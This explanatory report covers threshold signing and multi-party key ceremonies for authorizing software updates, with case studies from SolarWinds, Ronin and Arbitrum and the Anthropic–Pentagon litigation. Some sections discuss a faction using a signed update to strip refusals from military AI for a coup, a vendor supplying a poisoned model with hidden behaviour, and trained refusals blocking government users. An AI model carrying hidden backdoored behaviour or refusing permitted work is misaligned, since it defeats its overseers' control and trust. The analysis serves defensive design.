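# Threshold Signing and Multi-Party Key Ceremonies for Authorizing Software Updates

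## What update signing is and why one key gives control

A software update replaces some or all of the programs on a device with a newer version. Phones, cars, routers and aircraft receive updates for years after they leave the factory, usually over the internet and often without supervision. An update can make a device do anything its hardware allows, so most devices will install one only if it carries a valid digital signature, a short piece of data that nobody can compute without a particular secret key. Update signing means making and checking these signatures. Usually one key is enough to sign an update, so whoever can use that key decides what software every device of that kind runs.

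Threshold signing instead requires several independent key holders to approve an update before devices will accept it. Each holder is a person or organization that controls one key or one share of a key. Holders often create or use their keys in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure carried out in front of witnesses and recorded on video.

An update is "essentially authorized remote code execution", according to *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Remote code execution means running a program of one's choice on someone else's machine from a distance, and it is about the worst thing an intruder can achieve. On this account, an update does the same thing to a device as an attack, except that the update is authorized.

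### One update, from developer to device

Suppose a company sells patrol drones to police forces and wants to fix a fault in how they hold altitude. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work among a developer, a signer and a verifier. The developer changes the source code, the text programmers write and read. A build system, a set of automated computers, turns the source code into a binary. The binary is the file of machine instructions that the drone will run, and hardly anyone can tell what it will do by looking at it.

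The signer, who may work for the same company or an outside one, first computes a hash of the binary, which is a fingerprint of fixed length. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash whatever the file's size. Changing one bit of the file changes roughly half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so signing the hash is as good as signing the file.

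Signing takes a pair of keys, which are numbers with a mathematical link between them. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. RSA, one of the older signature methods still in use, shows the link well in miniature. Let the public key be n = 33 and e = 3, let the private key be d = 7, and pretend that the hash is the number h = 5. The signer computes

s = h^d mod n = 5^7 mod 33 = 14,

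where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. The signature is 14. The drone has only the public key, and it computes

s^e mod n = 14^3 mod 33 = 5.

It also hashes the file it received and compares the two results. They match, so the signature is valid. A forger would need d, and getting d from the public key means splitting n into its prime factors. That is easy when n is 33, but real keys commonly use an n of more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly factored one of those. Quantum computers may change that. Moran gave about 2030 as the worst-case date for using one to extract such keys, and recommended a different family of signatures for any checking code that a manufacturer fixes permanently into a chip.

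The security of the updates now depends on d staying secret. Cooper and colleagues advise the signer to generate the key pair on a well-protected device, and careful companies use a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that stores the private key and signs without releasing it. An HSM makes the key very hard to copy but gives much less protection against misuse, because a person or malware with permission to send it hashes will get signatures back.

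The company also has to get its public key into the drones. It can ask a certification authority, an organisation that checks identities, for a certificate that ties the key to the company's name, but the drone then needs the authority's public key to check the certificate. This chain of checks ends at the trust anchor, the public key (or set of keys and threshold) that the device trusts from the start, typically because the factory put it there. Cooper and colleagues point out that a trust anchor deserves only as much confidence as the way people install, store and manage it. Someone who can replace the anchor can install their own public key and sign updates with the matching private key, without stealing any keys.

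In Moran's design, the signature covers a manifest, a small file that describes the update and tells the device how to handle it. Manifests are one kind of metadata, the signed files a device uses to work out which updates are valid. The manifest and the binary can then reach the drone over Wi-Fi, through a hired delivery network or on a USB stick. The drone does not have to trust the carrier, because the signature check will fail if anything has been altered. A hostile network can still delay or block the update.

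On arrival the drone runs through its checks:

- whether the signature verifies under a trust anchor, and whether the drone's policy allows that signer to authorize this update
- whether the binary is intact
- whether the maker and model named in the manifest are the drone's own
- whether the update's sequence number is higher than that of the software already running, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known hole

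If all of that succeeds, the drone stores the new binary and restarts. The bootloader, a small program that runs first when the power comes on, verifies the binary again and starts it. Moran expects the whole sequence to run on small connected devices without any user taking part, so nobody at the police station has to approve the update or know about it.

### What a valid signature proves

According to Cooper and colleagues, a signature assures the recipient that the code has not changed since signing and identifies who controlled the code at that time. The first claim holds up well. The second goes further than the mathematics supports, because the mathematics establishes only that someone applied the private key to this hash. Concluding that the company meant to release the code requires a further inference about people and office procedures. Cooper and colleagues themselves list ways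 that inference can fail, including theft of the key, certificates issued without authority and the signing of malicious code.

The engineer who approves the drone company's releases may be dishonest, or she may be honest but coerced by the police. She may also be honest and free to refuse but mistaken about what she is approving, because she sees only a file name and 64 characters of hash. Signing without being able to verify what an update contains or does is called blind signing, and it is common. In all three cases the signature is 14, and the drone installs the update.

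The third case has happened on a large scale. The Texas company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring and managing computer networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes Orion as widely used in the federal government. Administrators commonly gave it sweeping privileges over the networks it monitored. Intruders whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service got into SolarWinds' systems. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that they had been inside for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested inserting code into Orion. They later inserted malicious code into versions released between March and June 2020.

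The intruders planted a tool in SolarWinds' automated build system that inserted malicious code into Orion as the source was compiled into binary. They did not change the stored source code, so a reviewer who read every line of it would have found nothing wrong. The company's ordinary process then signed the result with its legitimate certificate, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Because SolarWinds signed the malicious code itself, the intruders did not need to steal the signing key.

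Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, and SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. The estimate relies on a sample of network records, though the company says that government estimates are consistent with it. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) counts nine federal agencies among the victims. Some of the gap between 18,000 and 100 comes from customers who never installed the download or who ran it on servers without internet access. Much of the rest seems to come from the attackers' choice of targets. The malicious code reported back to them, and they were after secrets, so they picked which networks to enter, a choice the signature did not limit. On 13 December 2020, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products. Signed versions containing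 the malicious code had been in circulation for about nine months by then.

More signatures probably would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack by themselves, because three honest people who looked at the same compromised binary would likely all have signed it. SolarWinds changed its build process instead. It now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and compares the results, so an intruder has to compromise all three. Requiring more signatures helps when one key holder has a key stolen, acts maliciously or is coerced.

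### Several keys instead of one

A threshold, written t of n, is the rule that at least t of n key holders must approve an update before a device will accept it. The drones could use a 3 of 5 threshold, where the five holders might be the manufacturer, the police force, a government inspectorate, a court-appointed engineer and a university laboratory. Each holder has its own private key, and the drone's trust anchor now consists of five public keys and the number three. Any of the ten possible groups of three can approve an update. A thief with only two keys cannot get an update accepted, and if two holders lose their keys, the other three can still approve a repair.

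Any n − t + 1 key holders form a blocking group, the smallest group that can stop every update by declining to sign. For a 3-of-5 scheme, that is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 key holders. This assumes that the five decide separately. If all five are officials who answer to one minister, the drone still requires three signatures, but the minister decides whether the officials sign.

It also matters whether the company's systems or the device enforces the rule. Many companies already want two people to approve a release, which is good practice, and Cooper and colleagues mention signing systems in which two or more trusted agents must approve a request. But if one HSM still holds a complete private key, the rule is a setting in the company's own equipment, and an administrator with enough access can change it. Moran describes a stronger 2-of-2 arrangement for critical infrastructure, in which the device rejects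 firmware unless both its author and the device's operator have signed. Nobody at the manufacturer can waive the operator's signature by reconfiguring the manufacturer's systems.

Schemes of this general kind have been in use for years, and most of the practical experience comes from four of them. The Update Framework is an open design for software repositories. Its *Security* document assumes that attackers will eventually obtain some keys, so the design relies on thresholds, fast key replacement and little trust in the most exposed keys. Uptane is an update framework for ground vehicles and, according to its first white paper, is designed to limit the damage even when attackers take over servers or bribe operators. Sigstore, which mainly serves open-source software, ties signatures to a login identity and records them in a transparency log, a public, append-only record in which outsiders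 can detect later alteration. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*, the DNSSEC root key ceremonies are public events, normally held four times a year, at which participants follow a published script on a live stream to use the key at the top of the internet's naming system.

The DNSSEC ceremonies authorize keys for internet names, not software updates. They are relevant here because they are the best-documented key ceremonies and because the key they protect is a trust anchor, which software all over the world relies on to check internet names. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* records that the latest replacement for this key has been signing since 11 October 2026.

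### From updates to force

If machines replace the soldiers and police officers who could refuse an order, whoever controls the machines' software updates may also control the use of force. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that human reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and that fully autonomous military systems could let one person carry out a coup with no human support. They add that the plotter would not need to automate the entire force, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening.

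A general whose soldiers refuse an order has to persuade, frighten or replace them, and they talk to one another while he does it. A machine's refusal, if its makers gave it one, is part of its software, which an update can change. An AI system can be signed like any other set of files. Its behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these can be hashed like any other data. Forethought recommends hashing the weights straight after training and keeping the hash in several safe places, so that people can check later whether anyone has tampered with the model.

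A faction is a group inside a state, armed force or company that acts together to gain control outside the lawful process. If a faction held the one signing key, it could use a single signed update to try to remove the refusal from every system in operational use that accepts the key. The same update could delete a requirement that several officers approve each order, one of Forethought's proposals, because that requirement would probably also be implemented in software. A threshold on the signing key would hinder the faction only if the faction had no easier route to the machine. A patrol drone, for example, also takes settings, mission data and repairs from people who may never sign anything.

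## Listing who can change a fielded military or police AI system

A threshold on the signing key protects only what the signature covers, so the first step is to list every way to change what a fielded system (one already in operational use) does, and who can make each change. Suppose the patrol drones now carry a model that compares faces in the street with a list of wanted people, and a language model at headquarters reads the alerts and recommends where to send officers. There are at least eight ways to change that system. Products differ, so the table gives common arrangements, and a real inventory would have to check each one.

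| Route | Who usually controls it | Does an update signature normally cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The AI developer trains them; the operator or a cloud provider installs them | Often, if they ship inside a device update; less often on a server |
| Application code, such as the program that turns a face match into an alert | The vendor or a contractor | Usually on devices, less consistently on servers |
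| Firmware, the low-level software in cameras, radios and motors | The hardware maker | Usually, on recent devices |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives with every request | The contractor or the operator | Rarely |
| Configuration, such as the match score that triggers an alert | The operator's administrators, sometimes the vendor from a distance | Rarely |
| Target or watch lists | Intelligence staff or police analysts | Rarely |
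| Tool permissions, which decide what databases, radios or weapons a model can use | The operator's administrators | Rarely |
| Choice of which model answers a request | Whoever runs the platform | No, and every model on offer may carry a valid signature |

Changes that need no signature can do as much harm as signed ones. If a police drone alerts officers at a match score of 0.95 and an administrator lowers the cut-off to 0.80, officers will stop many more people, including more of the wrong people, even though the weights, code and signatures are unchanged. Adding a journalist's photograph to the watch list takes even less effort.

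Operators can technically sign prompts, settings and watch lists too. They mostly leave them unsigned because they change them too often, sometimes several times a day, for several independent key holders to keep up.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs inside the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. In 2024 CrowdStrike had two ways to change what Falcon did. New versions of the program went through a full release process, including certification by Microsoft, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Content files, which specify the suspicious behaviour Falcon looks for, went straight to customers' machines, even when those customers had chosen to run an older version.

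On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a content file that made its Falcon security software look for a twenty-first input value when the program supplied only twenty. Falcon read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the fault hit 8.5 million machines, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published the following month, explains that its tests missed the mismatch because earlier content files had never made the program examine the twenty-first value.

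This was an accident, but an attacker could use the same route. The owners of the crashed machines had already accepted the program running on them, so a panel of key holders that approved new versions of Falcon would not have been asked to approve anything that night. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing content in stages and giving customers more control over when they receive it.

### Body cameras in Edmonton

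Vendors and police forces often split control of police equipment. Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, signs and delivers the firmware for its cameras, and the force does not add its own signature. When an officer docks a camera at the end of a shift, the dock uploads the day's video to Axon's cloud service and installs any new firmware Axon has released.

In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition. The Associated Press reported that one watch list held 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as dangerous or high-risk, and another held 724 people with serious warrants. Axon could change how the cameras recorded and how the software matched faces, while the police decided whose faces it looked for. Threshold signing for Axon's firmware would therefore not control changes to the watch lists.

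### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has spent much of 2026 in court against the US Department of Defense. The case is largely about who can change a military AI system and when. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. The department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025, on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 it asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

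On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to address sabotage of government systems. He used two statutes, so two courts have ruled.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the risk assessment. He argued that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon to run a "black box controlled by a hostile party". A government court filing, which AFP described in Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military* (2026), added that Anthropic might alter the model before an operation began. That would require only that the Pentagon accept a doctored version, whereas altering Claude during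 an operation would require access to a running system.

Anthropic's answer deals mostly with access to running systems. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, wrote in a March declaration that the company had never been able to "cause Claude to stop working, alter its functionality, shut off access" or otherwise endanger operations, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, Anthropic says that once Claude is running inside a secure government network, the company has "no back door or remote kill switch", its staff cannot log in to modify the model, and it cannot push "undisclosed or unsanctioned changes". If cleared Anthropic engineers work on a deployed model, the Pentagon grants them access and supervises them.

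The wording leaves room for changes that the Pentagon knows about and accepts, and the brief acknowledges that Anthropic can influence its models before deployment, so it matters who approves a new version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew its account of the update process from Ramasamy's declaration, which the government did not rebut. Each Claude update is a new model that completely replaces the deployed one, rather than a patch. Anthropic trains the new model and gives it to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. Before it can go into operational use, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and evaluate it independently, comparing its answers to realistic prompts with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

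The government backed away from its argument about real-time access. In his declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk in model updates, and the government later told the California court that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". By the summer, its case depended on the possibility that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" new version.

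That is a more serious worry, because testers who sample a model's answers can miss behaviour hidden in its weights. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas said it was still unpredictable. Anthropic replies that this is true of every large language model. It also argues that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's contract quietly and kept its place in the supply chain. This second argument is some evidence about Anthropic's motives, but it does not help the Pentagon detect a doctored model from a supplier that did sign quietly.

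On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had stretched a statute aimed at covert sabotage to cover an open disagreement about contract terms. The court noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The court accepted that Anthropic could not reach its deployed models, but it also observed that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. The court treated this as a reason not to single out Anthropic, but it is also a reason to include every such vendor in an inventory of who can change a fielded system.

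The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. It applied a different statute, from 2018, whose definition of supply chain risk includes an adversary who would "otherwise manipulate" a system. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

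The majority had evidence beyond suspicion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California record describes one episode of refusals, in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Even so, a refusal that a company trains into its model for safety can look much like obstruction to the customer. The majority concluded that the President and the Secretary, not judges, must weigh such risks.

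Neither decision is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to do so, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Ninth Circuit case in the California litigation was still open in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors unsure what now counts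 as a supply chain risk. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

### What the Pentagon could change without Anthropic

Putting new Claude weights on a classified network works somewhat like a 2-of-2 threshold, because Anthropic must supply the model and the Pentagon must approve it. However, the Pentagon's approval is an office procedure, which the people who run the Pentagon can change.

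Most of the other ways to change the system did not involve Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the two usage restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its terms. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance in breach of the contract, Anthropic might never have found out.

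That week in February also shows how quickly an order can change which model agencies use. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI platform for federal agencies, said it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic, and OpenAI then agreed to supply its technology to the military, according to AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026).

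An agency may have good reasons to change supplier, and both sides in the litigation agree that the Pentagon may choose its own. But a faction that wanted a more obedient model could also switch suppliers. If it controlled the platform and had another model ready, it would not need to steal Anthropic's keys or persuade anyone there to sign.

### What US rules already require

US government security rules do include a two-person requirement for changes, as an option. The main catalogue is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a long list of security controls from which federal agencies assemble the protections for each system. Two entries bear directly on the problem:

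- AC-3(2) tells an organization to enforce dual authorization, meaning approval by two authorized people, for privileged commands or other actions that the organization chooses.
- CM-5(4) tells it to enforce dual authorization for changes to the system components and system-level information that it chooses.

The wording is broad enough to cover most of the entries in the table. An agency could name the system prompt, the alert threshold and the tool permissions under CM-5(4), and list "adding a person to the watch list" as an action under AC-3(2), but it could also name very little. The controls do not require the two people to come from different organizations, so two administrators who report to the same commander would satisfy them. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and warns agencies to consider what happens when an emergency requires an immediate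 response.

NIST also publishes baselines, the sets of controls that agencies start from for systems of low, moderate and high impact. None of the three includes either dual-authorization control, AC-3(2) or CM-5(4). The high baseline includes SI-7(15), which requires cryptographic authentication of chosen software and firmware before installation, so a high-impact system has to check a signature on at least some of its software, but one signature is enough. Military and intelligence systems start from a separate instruction, CNSSI 1253, which draws on the same catalogue. Any agency can add the dual-authorization controls to its own systems.

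## Choosing the key holders and the threshold

The designer of a threshold scheme has to decide how many approvals to require and who should give them. Setting the number takes simple arithmetic, but choosing the key holders is harder and usually matters more. If the key holders all answer to one person, the threshold has the same weakness as NIST's dual-authorization controls.

### Approving and blocking

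If t of n key holders must sign to approve an update, any n − t + 1 of them can block it. With n fixed, each extra signature required for approval reduces the number of holders needed to block an update by one.

The blocking number is also the number of honest holders needed to prevent a forgery, because if that many refuse to sign, fewer than t remain. L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework*, part of a rating system for blockchain networks, uses the same formula to calculate how many committee members must be honest.

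To compare thresholds, suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance per year of gaining use of any one key, that each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable when an update needs signing, and that all these events are independent.

| Threshold | Holders who can approve | Holders who can block | Chance of a forged update | Chance that signing fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
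| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.00000008% | 52% |

The 3-of-5 forgery figure comes from adding up the ways an attacker can get three or more keys. The chance of getting three particular keys and missing the other two is 0.05³ × 0.95², and there are ten possible groups of three:

- exactly three keys: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.00113
- exactly four keys: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.00003
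- all five keys: 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

The total is about 0.00116, or 0.12%. In general, if p is the chance of getting one key and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys out of n,

P(forgery) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = t to n.

For 5 of 7 this gives about 0.000006, or one chance in 166,000. The same formula gives the chance that signing fails, with p = 0.10 and the sum starting at n − t + 1. Three absences stop either a 3-of-5 or a 5-of-7 scheme, but three absences are more likely among seven holders, so the risk rises from about 0.9% for 3-of-5 to 2.6% for 5-of-7.

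Moving from 3 of 5 to 5 of 7 therefore makes forgery almost 200 times less likely and failed signing three times more likely. A 4-of-7 scheme would have lower risks than 3 of 5 for both forgery (0.02%) and failed signing (0.27%). Adding holders can reduce both risks if the new holders are as careful and independent as the first five, but that is a hard condition to meet. Requiring all seven makes forgery nearly impossible in theory, but signing would fail more than half the time, and one bribed or arrested holder could stop every security fix.

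Key holders can reduce absences by testing their keys. Base, a blockchain network, requires the people who approve its upgrades to sign a test message at regular intervals to confirm that they still control their keys.

A high threshold is dangerous when safety depends on the holders acting. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes a possible attack on OP Mainnet, a network where ten of thirteen key holders could reverse a false record of who owned what. The foundation behind the network could have switched to a mode in which only it could post or challenge records, then posted a false one. By bribing four of the thirteen holders to do nothing for seven days, it could have taken all the money. If the threshold had been 13 of 13, one bribe would have been enough. Similarly, if police drones are already running a malicious update and five of seven holders must sign its replacement, three corrupt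 holders can keep the malicious update running by refusing to sign.

One remedy is to require fewer key holders to pause a system than to change it. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the large public blockchain Ethereum, suggests letting any single key holder delay withdrawals from a network for a week or two, while still requiring six of eight to agree to any change. The equivalent for a drone might be to let any single key holder postpone a new update, though an attacker who got one key could then postpone an urgent repair.

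### When one event reaches several keys

The percentages in the table are only illustrations, since nobody has good figures for how often key holders turn out to be corrupt. The designers of the DNSSEC root key ceremonies assumed that 5% of participants are dishonest and aimed for less than a one-in-a-million chance that conspirators could compromise the key, according to a description of their specification quoted in *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony* (Kolkman, 2015). If the risks multiply, compromising the key must take at least five people to meet that target, since 0.05⁴ is one in 160,000 and 0.05⁵ is one in 3.2 million. But conspirators recruit each other, so one participant's dishonesty can make another's more likely, and then the risks can't simply be multiplied.

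Suppose one minister can give orders to two of the five key holders for the police drones, the police and the government inspectorate, and also controls the contract that keeps a third, the manufacturer, in business. If a faction has a 5% chance of capturing the minister, it has at least a 5% chance of getting three signatures. Adding the small risk that someone steals three keys anyway brings the total to 5.1%, which is more than forty times the 0.12% in the table and slightly worse than the risk with one key. If the minister controls only two of the five holders, a faction that captures the minister still needs one more key, and the overall risk is about 0.8%.

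Buterin assumes in his calculation that each key holder has an independent 10% chance of "breaking", which covers both signing the wrong thing and failing to sign the right one. Under that assumption, a 4-of-7 group approves something wrong 0.27% of the time and a 6-of-8 group 0.002% of the time. But he warns that real members have "common mode failures", because they may collude, or the same people may coerce or hack all of them.

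Holders can depend on the same thing in at least six ways:

- A shared employer can tell them to sign and dismiss them if they refuse. For the DNSSEC root, IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* rules out anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, which coordinates internet names, with its affiliate PTI, or with Verisign, a company that helps run the root.
- A shared appointing power can choose loyal people at the start, or replace the others later.
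- In a shared jurisdiction, one court order or emergency law can bind them all.
- Shared hardware can have one flaw that exposes every key. ICANN (2026) reports that IANA installed a single model of HSM, the Thales Luna G7, for its newest root key.
- Shared software can show every holder the same false information. OpenZeppelin's *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* cites the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, where the attackers are believed to have broken into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which made the signing tool.
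- A shared location lets one raid, fire or locked door reach several keys. Kolkman notes that the smart cards for activating the root key sit in the same building as the HSM, and that in an emergency ICANN staff could drill open the boxes and use them.

ICANN deliberately keeps the cards and the HSM together so that it can still use the key in an emergency, and it relies on outside volunteers to check the seals for tampering. A designer can count how many keys each employer, minister, court or supplier can reach. If an update needs t of n keys, a party that can reach at least t of them can approve the update alone, and a party that can reach at least n − t + 1 can block it.

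### The Ronin bridge theft

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. The company Sky Mavis built one called Ronin for its online game, Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, a program that holds deposits on one blockchain and releases them when it gets valid instructions from another. Nine computers, called validators, each had a key, and the bridge released a withdrawal if at least five signed.

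On 23 March 2022, thieves stole 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, digital currencies that Fortune (2022) valued at about $622 million in total. According to *Back to Building*, Ronin's account of the theft, the attackers had tricked a Sky Mavis employee and used that person's access to get into the company's systems. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so the thieves needed one more signature to reach the threshold of five.

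The intruders got the fifth signature they needed from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran its own validator. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Sky Mavis had asked the DAO for help, and the DAO gave the company permission to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March the intruders used it to sign for the DAO, which gave them the five valid signatures the bridge required. Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed for six days, until a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI later attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking operation.

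Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the company had set the threshold at five of nine because some validators kept falling out of sync with the network. After the theft, the company raised the threshold to eight, which reduced the number of validators needed to block an approval from five to two. It named the small number of validators as the root cause, replaced all of Sky Mavis's old validators, and announced plans to add many new ones.

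That diagnosis is only partly convincing. An intruder inside Sky Mavis needed only one of the other five keys. If each had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of getting at least one was about 23%, even without the forgotten permission. A majority rule with 21 validators would fail in much the same way if one company could get signatures from eleven of them. The designers needed to count the organisations that could produce signatures rather than the keys.

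### Security councils

Ethereum's developers have since written probably the most explicit working rules on the independence of people who approve software updates. The rules apply to rollups, networks that process transactions separately and post the results to Ethereum. A rollup's programs on Ethereum hold its users' money, so anyone who can update those programs can take it. An automatic proof system checks that the posted results are correct, but it may have bugs. Many rollups therefore have a security council, whose key holders can overrule the proof system or replace the programs.

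L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* grades rollups by how much power such people have. At Stage 0, the operators are largely in charge. For Stage 1, a council needs at least eight members, and at least 75% of them must agree to act. The members should be diverse, possibly from different companies and countries, and the council must publish their names or pseudonyms. Buterin adds that enough members to block a decision must come from outside the main organisation. On a 6-of-8 council, that means at least three outsiders, so the insiders cannot reach six signatures alone.

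L2BEAT also counts all the keys held by one organisation as a single member, then finds the smallest number of organisations that could reach the threshold. Suppose a 6-of-8 council has one company with three keys and five members with one each. L2BEAT would count six members, and the company and any three others could approve an update. The council would therefore count as 4-of-6, or 67%, and fail on both size and threshold. By the same count, Ronin's five signatures required only two organisations from the start, and the leftover permission reduced that to one.

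Bankless, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that only 8 of the 136 listed projects had reached Stage 1 when L2BEAT applied its revised rules in June 2025.

The framework also requires that users of a Stage 1 rollup have at least seven days to withdraw their money before an upgrade takes effect, unless the council started it. At Stage 2 the period is normally 30 days, and the council may intervene only when the software itself can demonstrate an error, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other.

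*The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets up a council of twelve for Arbitrum, one of the larger rollups, and any nine members can approve an upgrade. Holders of Arbitrum's tokens elect six members each year, with one vote per token. The constitution recommends that no more than three members be linked to the same organisation, because four could block a decision. Nine members can remove a colleague. Token holders can also remove a member if enough tokens are voted and five-sixths of the votes cast favour removal.

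A routine upgrade takes effect about 18 days after the council approves it. In an emergency, nine members can act at once but must publish a report afterwards. Routine upgrades used to need only seven signatures but now need nine, according to ChainSecurity, which audited the change. Tally, a site for such votes, records that the increase was meant to meet L2BEAT's requirements.

OpenZeppelin, a security company that was on the council when it reviewed these arrangements, listed ways an attacker might get around them, including threatening or bribing members, infecting their computers and running fake candidates for election. At the time, the council protected more than $14 billion, so an attacker could have profited even after bribing nine members with $1 billion each. Identity checks establish who the members are, but OpenZeppelin points out that they cannot show whether somebody else controls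 them.

OpenZeppelin also recommended letting a company that holds a seat have up to three keys, any one of which could sign for the seat. Under the table's assumptions, having three keys instead of one cuts the chance that the seat is unavailable from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the chance that an attacker can sign for it from 5% to about 14%.

### The April 2026 freeze

In April 2026 thieves took $292 million from a bridge belonging to another project, Kelp DAO, and part of the money ended up on Arbitrum. Late on 20 April, US Eastern time, the council froze 30,766 ether, which The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued at about $71.1 million.

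Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council moved the stolen ether. The council replaced one of Arbitrum's programs on Ethereum with a version that could send instructions in someone else's name. It used this version to move the ether, in the thief's name, to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it, then restored the original program. Other contributors had prepared the code, and the council members checked it before signing.

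Most people who replied to the announcement approved, but several were uneasy, including Robby Greenfield, who observed that the council could impersonate any address in the same way, for any purpose. The threshold ensured that nine signers agreed, but it did not limit what they could approve. The constitution reserves emergency powers for a "true security emergency", but the nine signers decide what counts as one, and in this case the theft had come from someone else's bridge.

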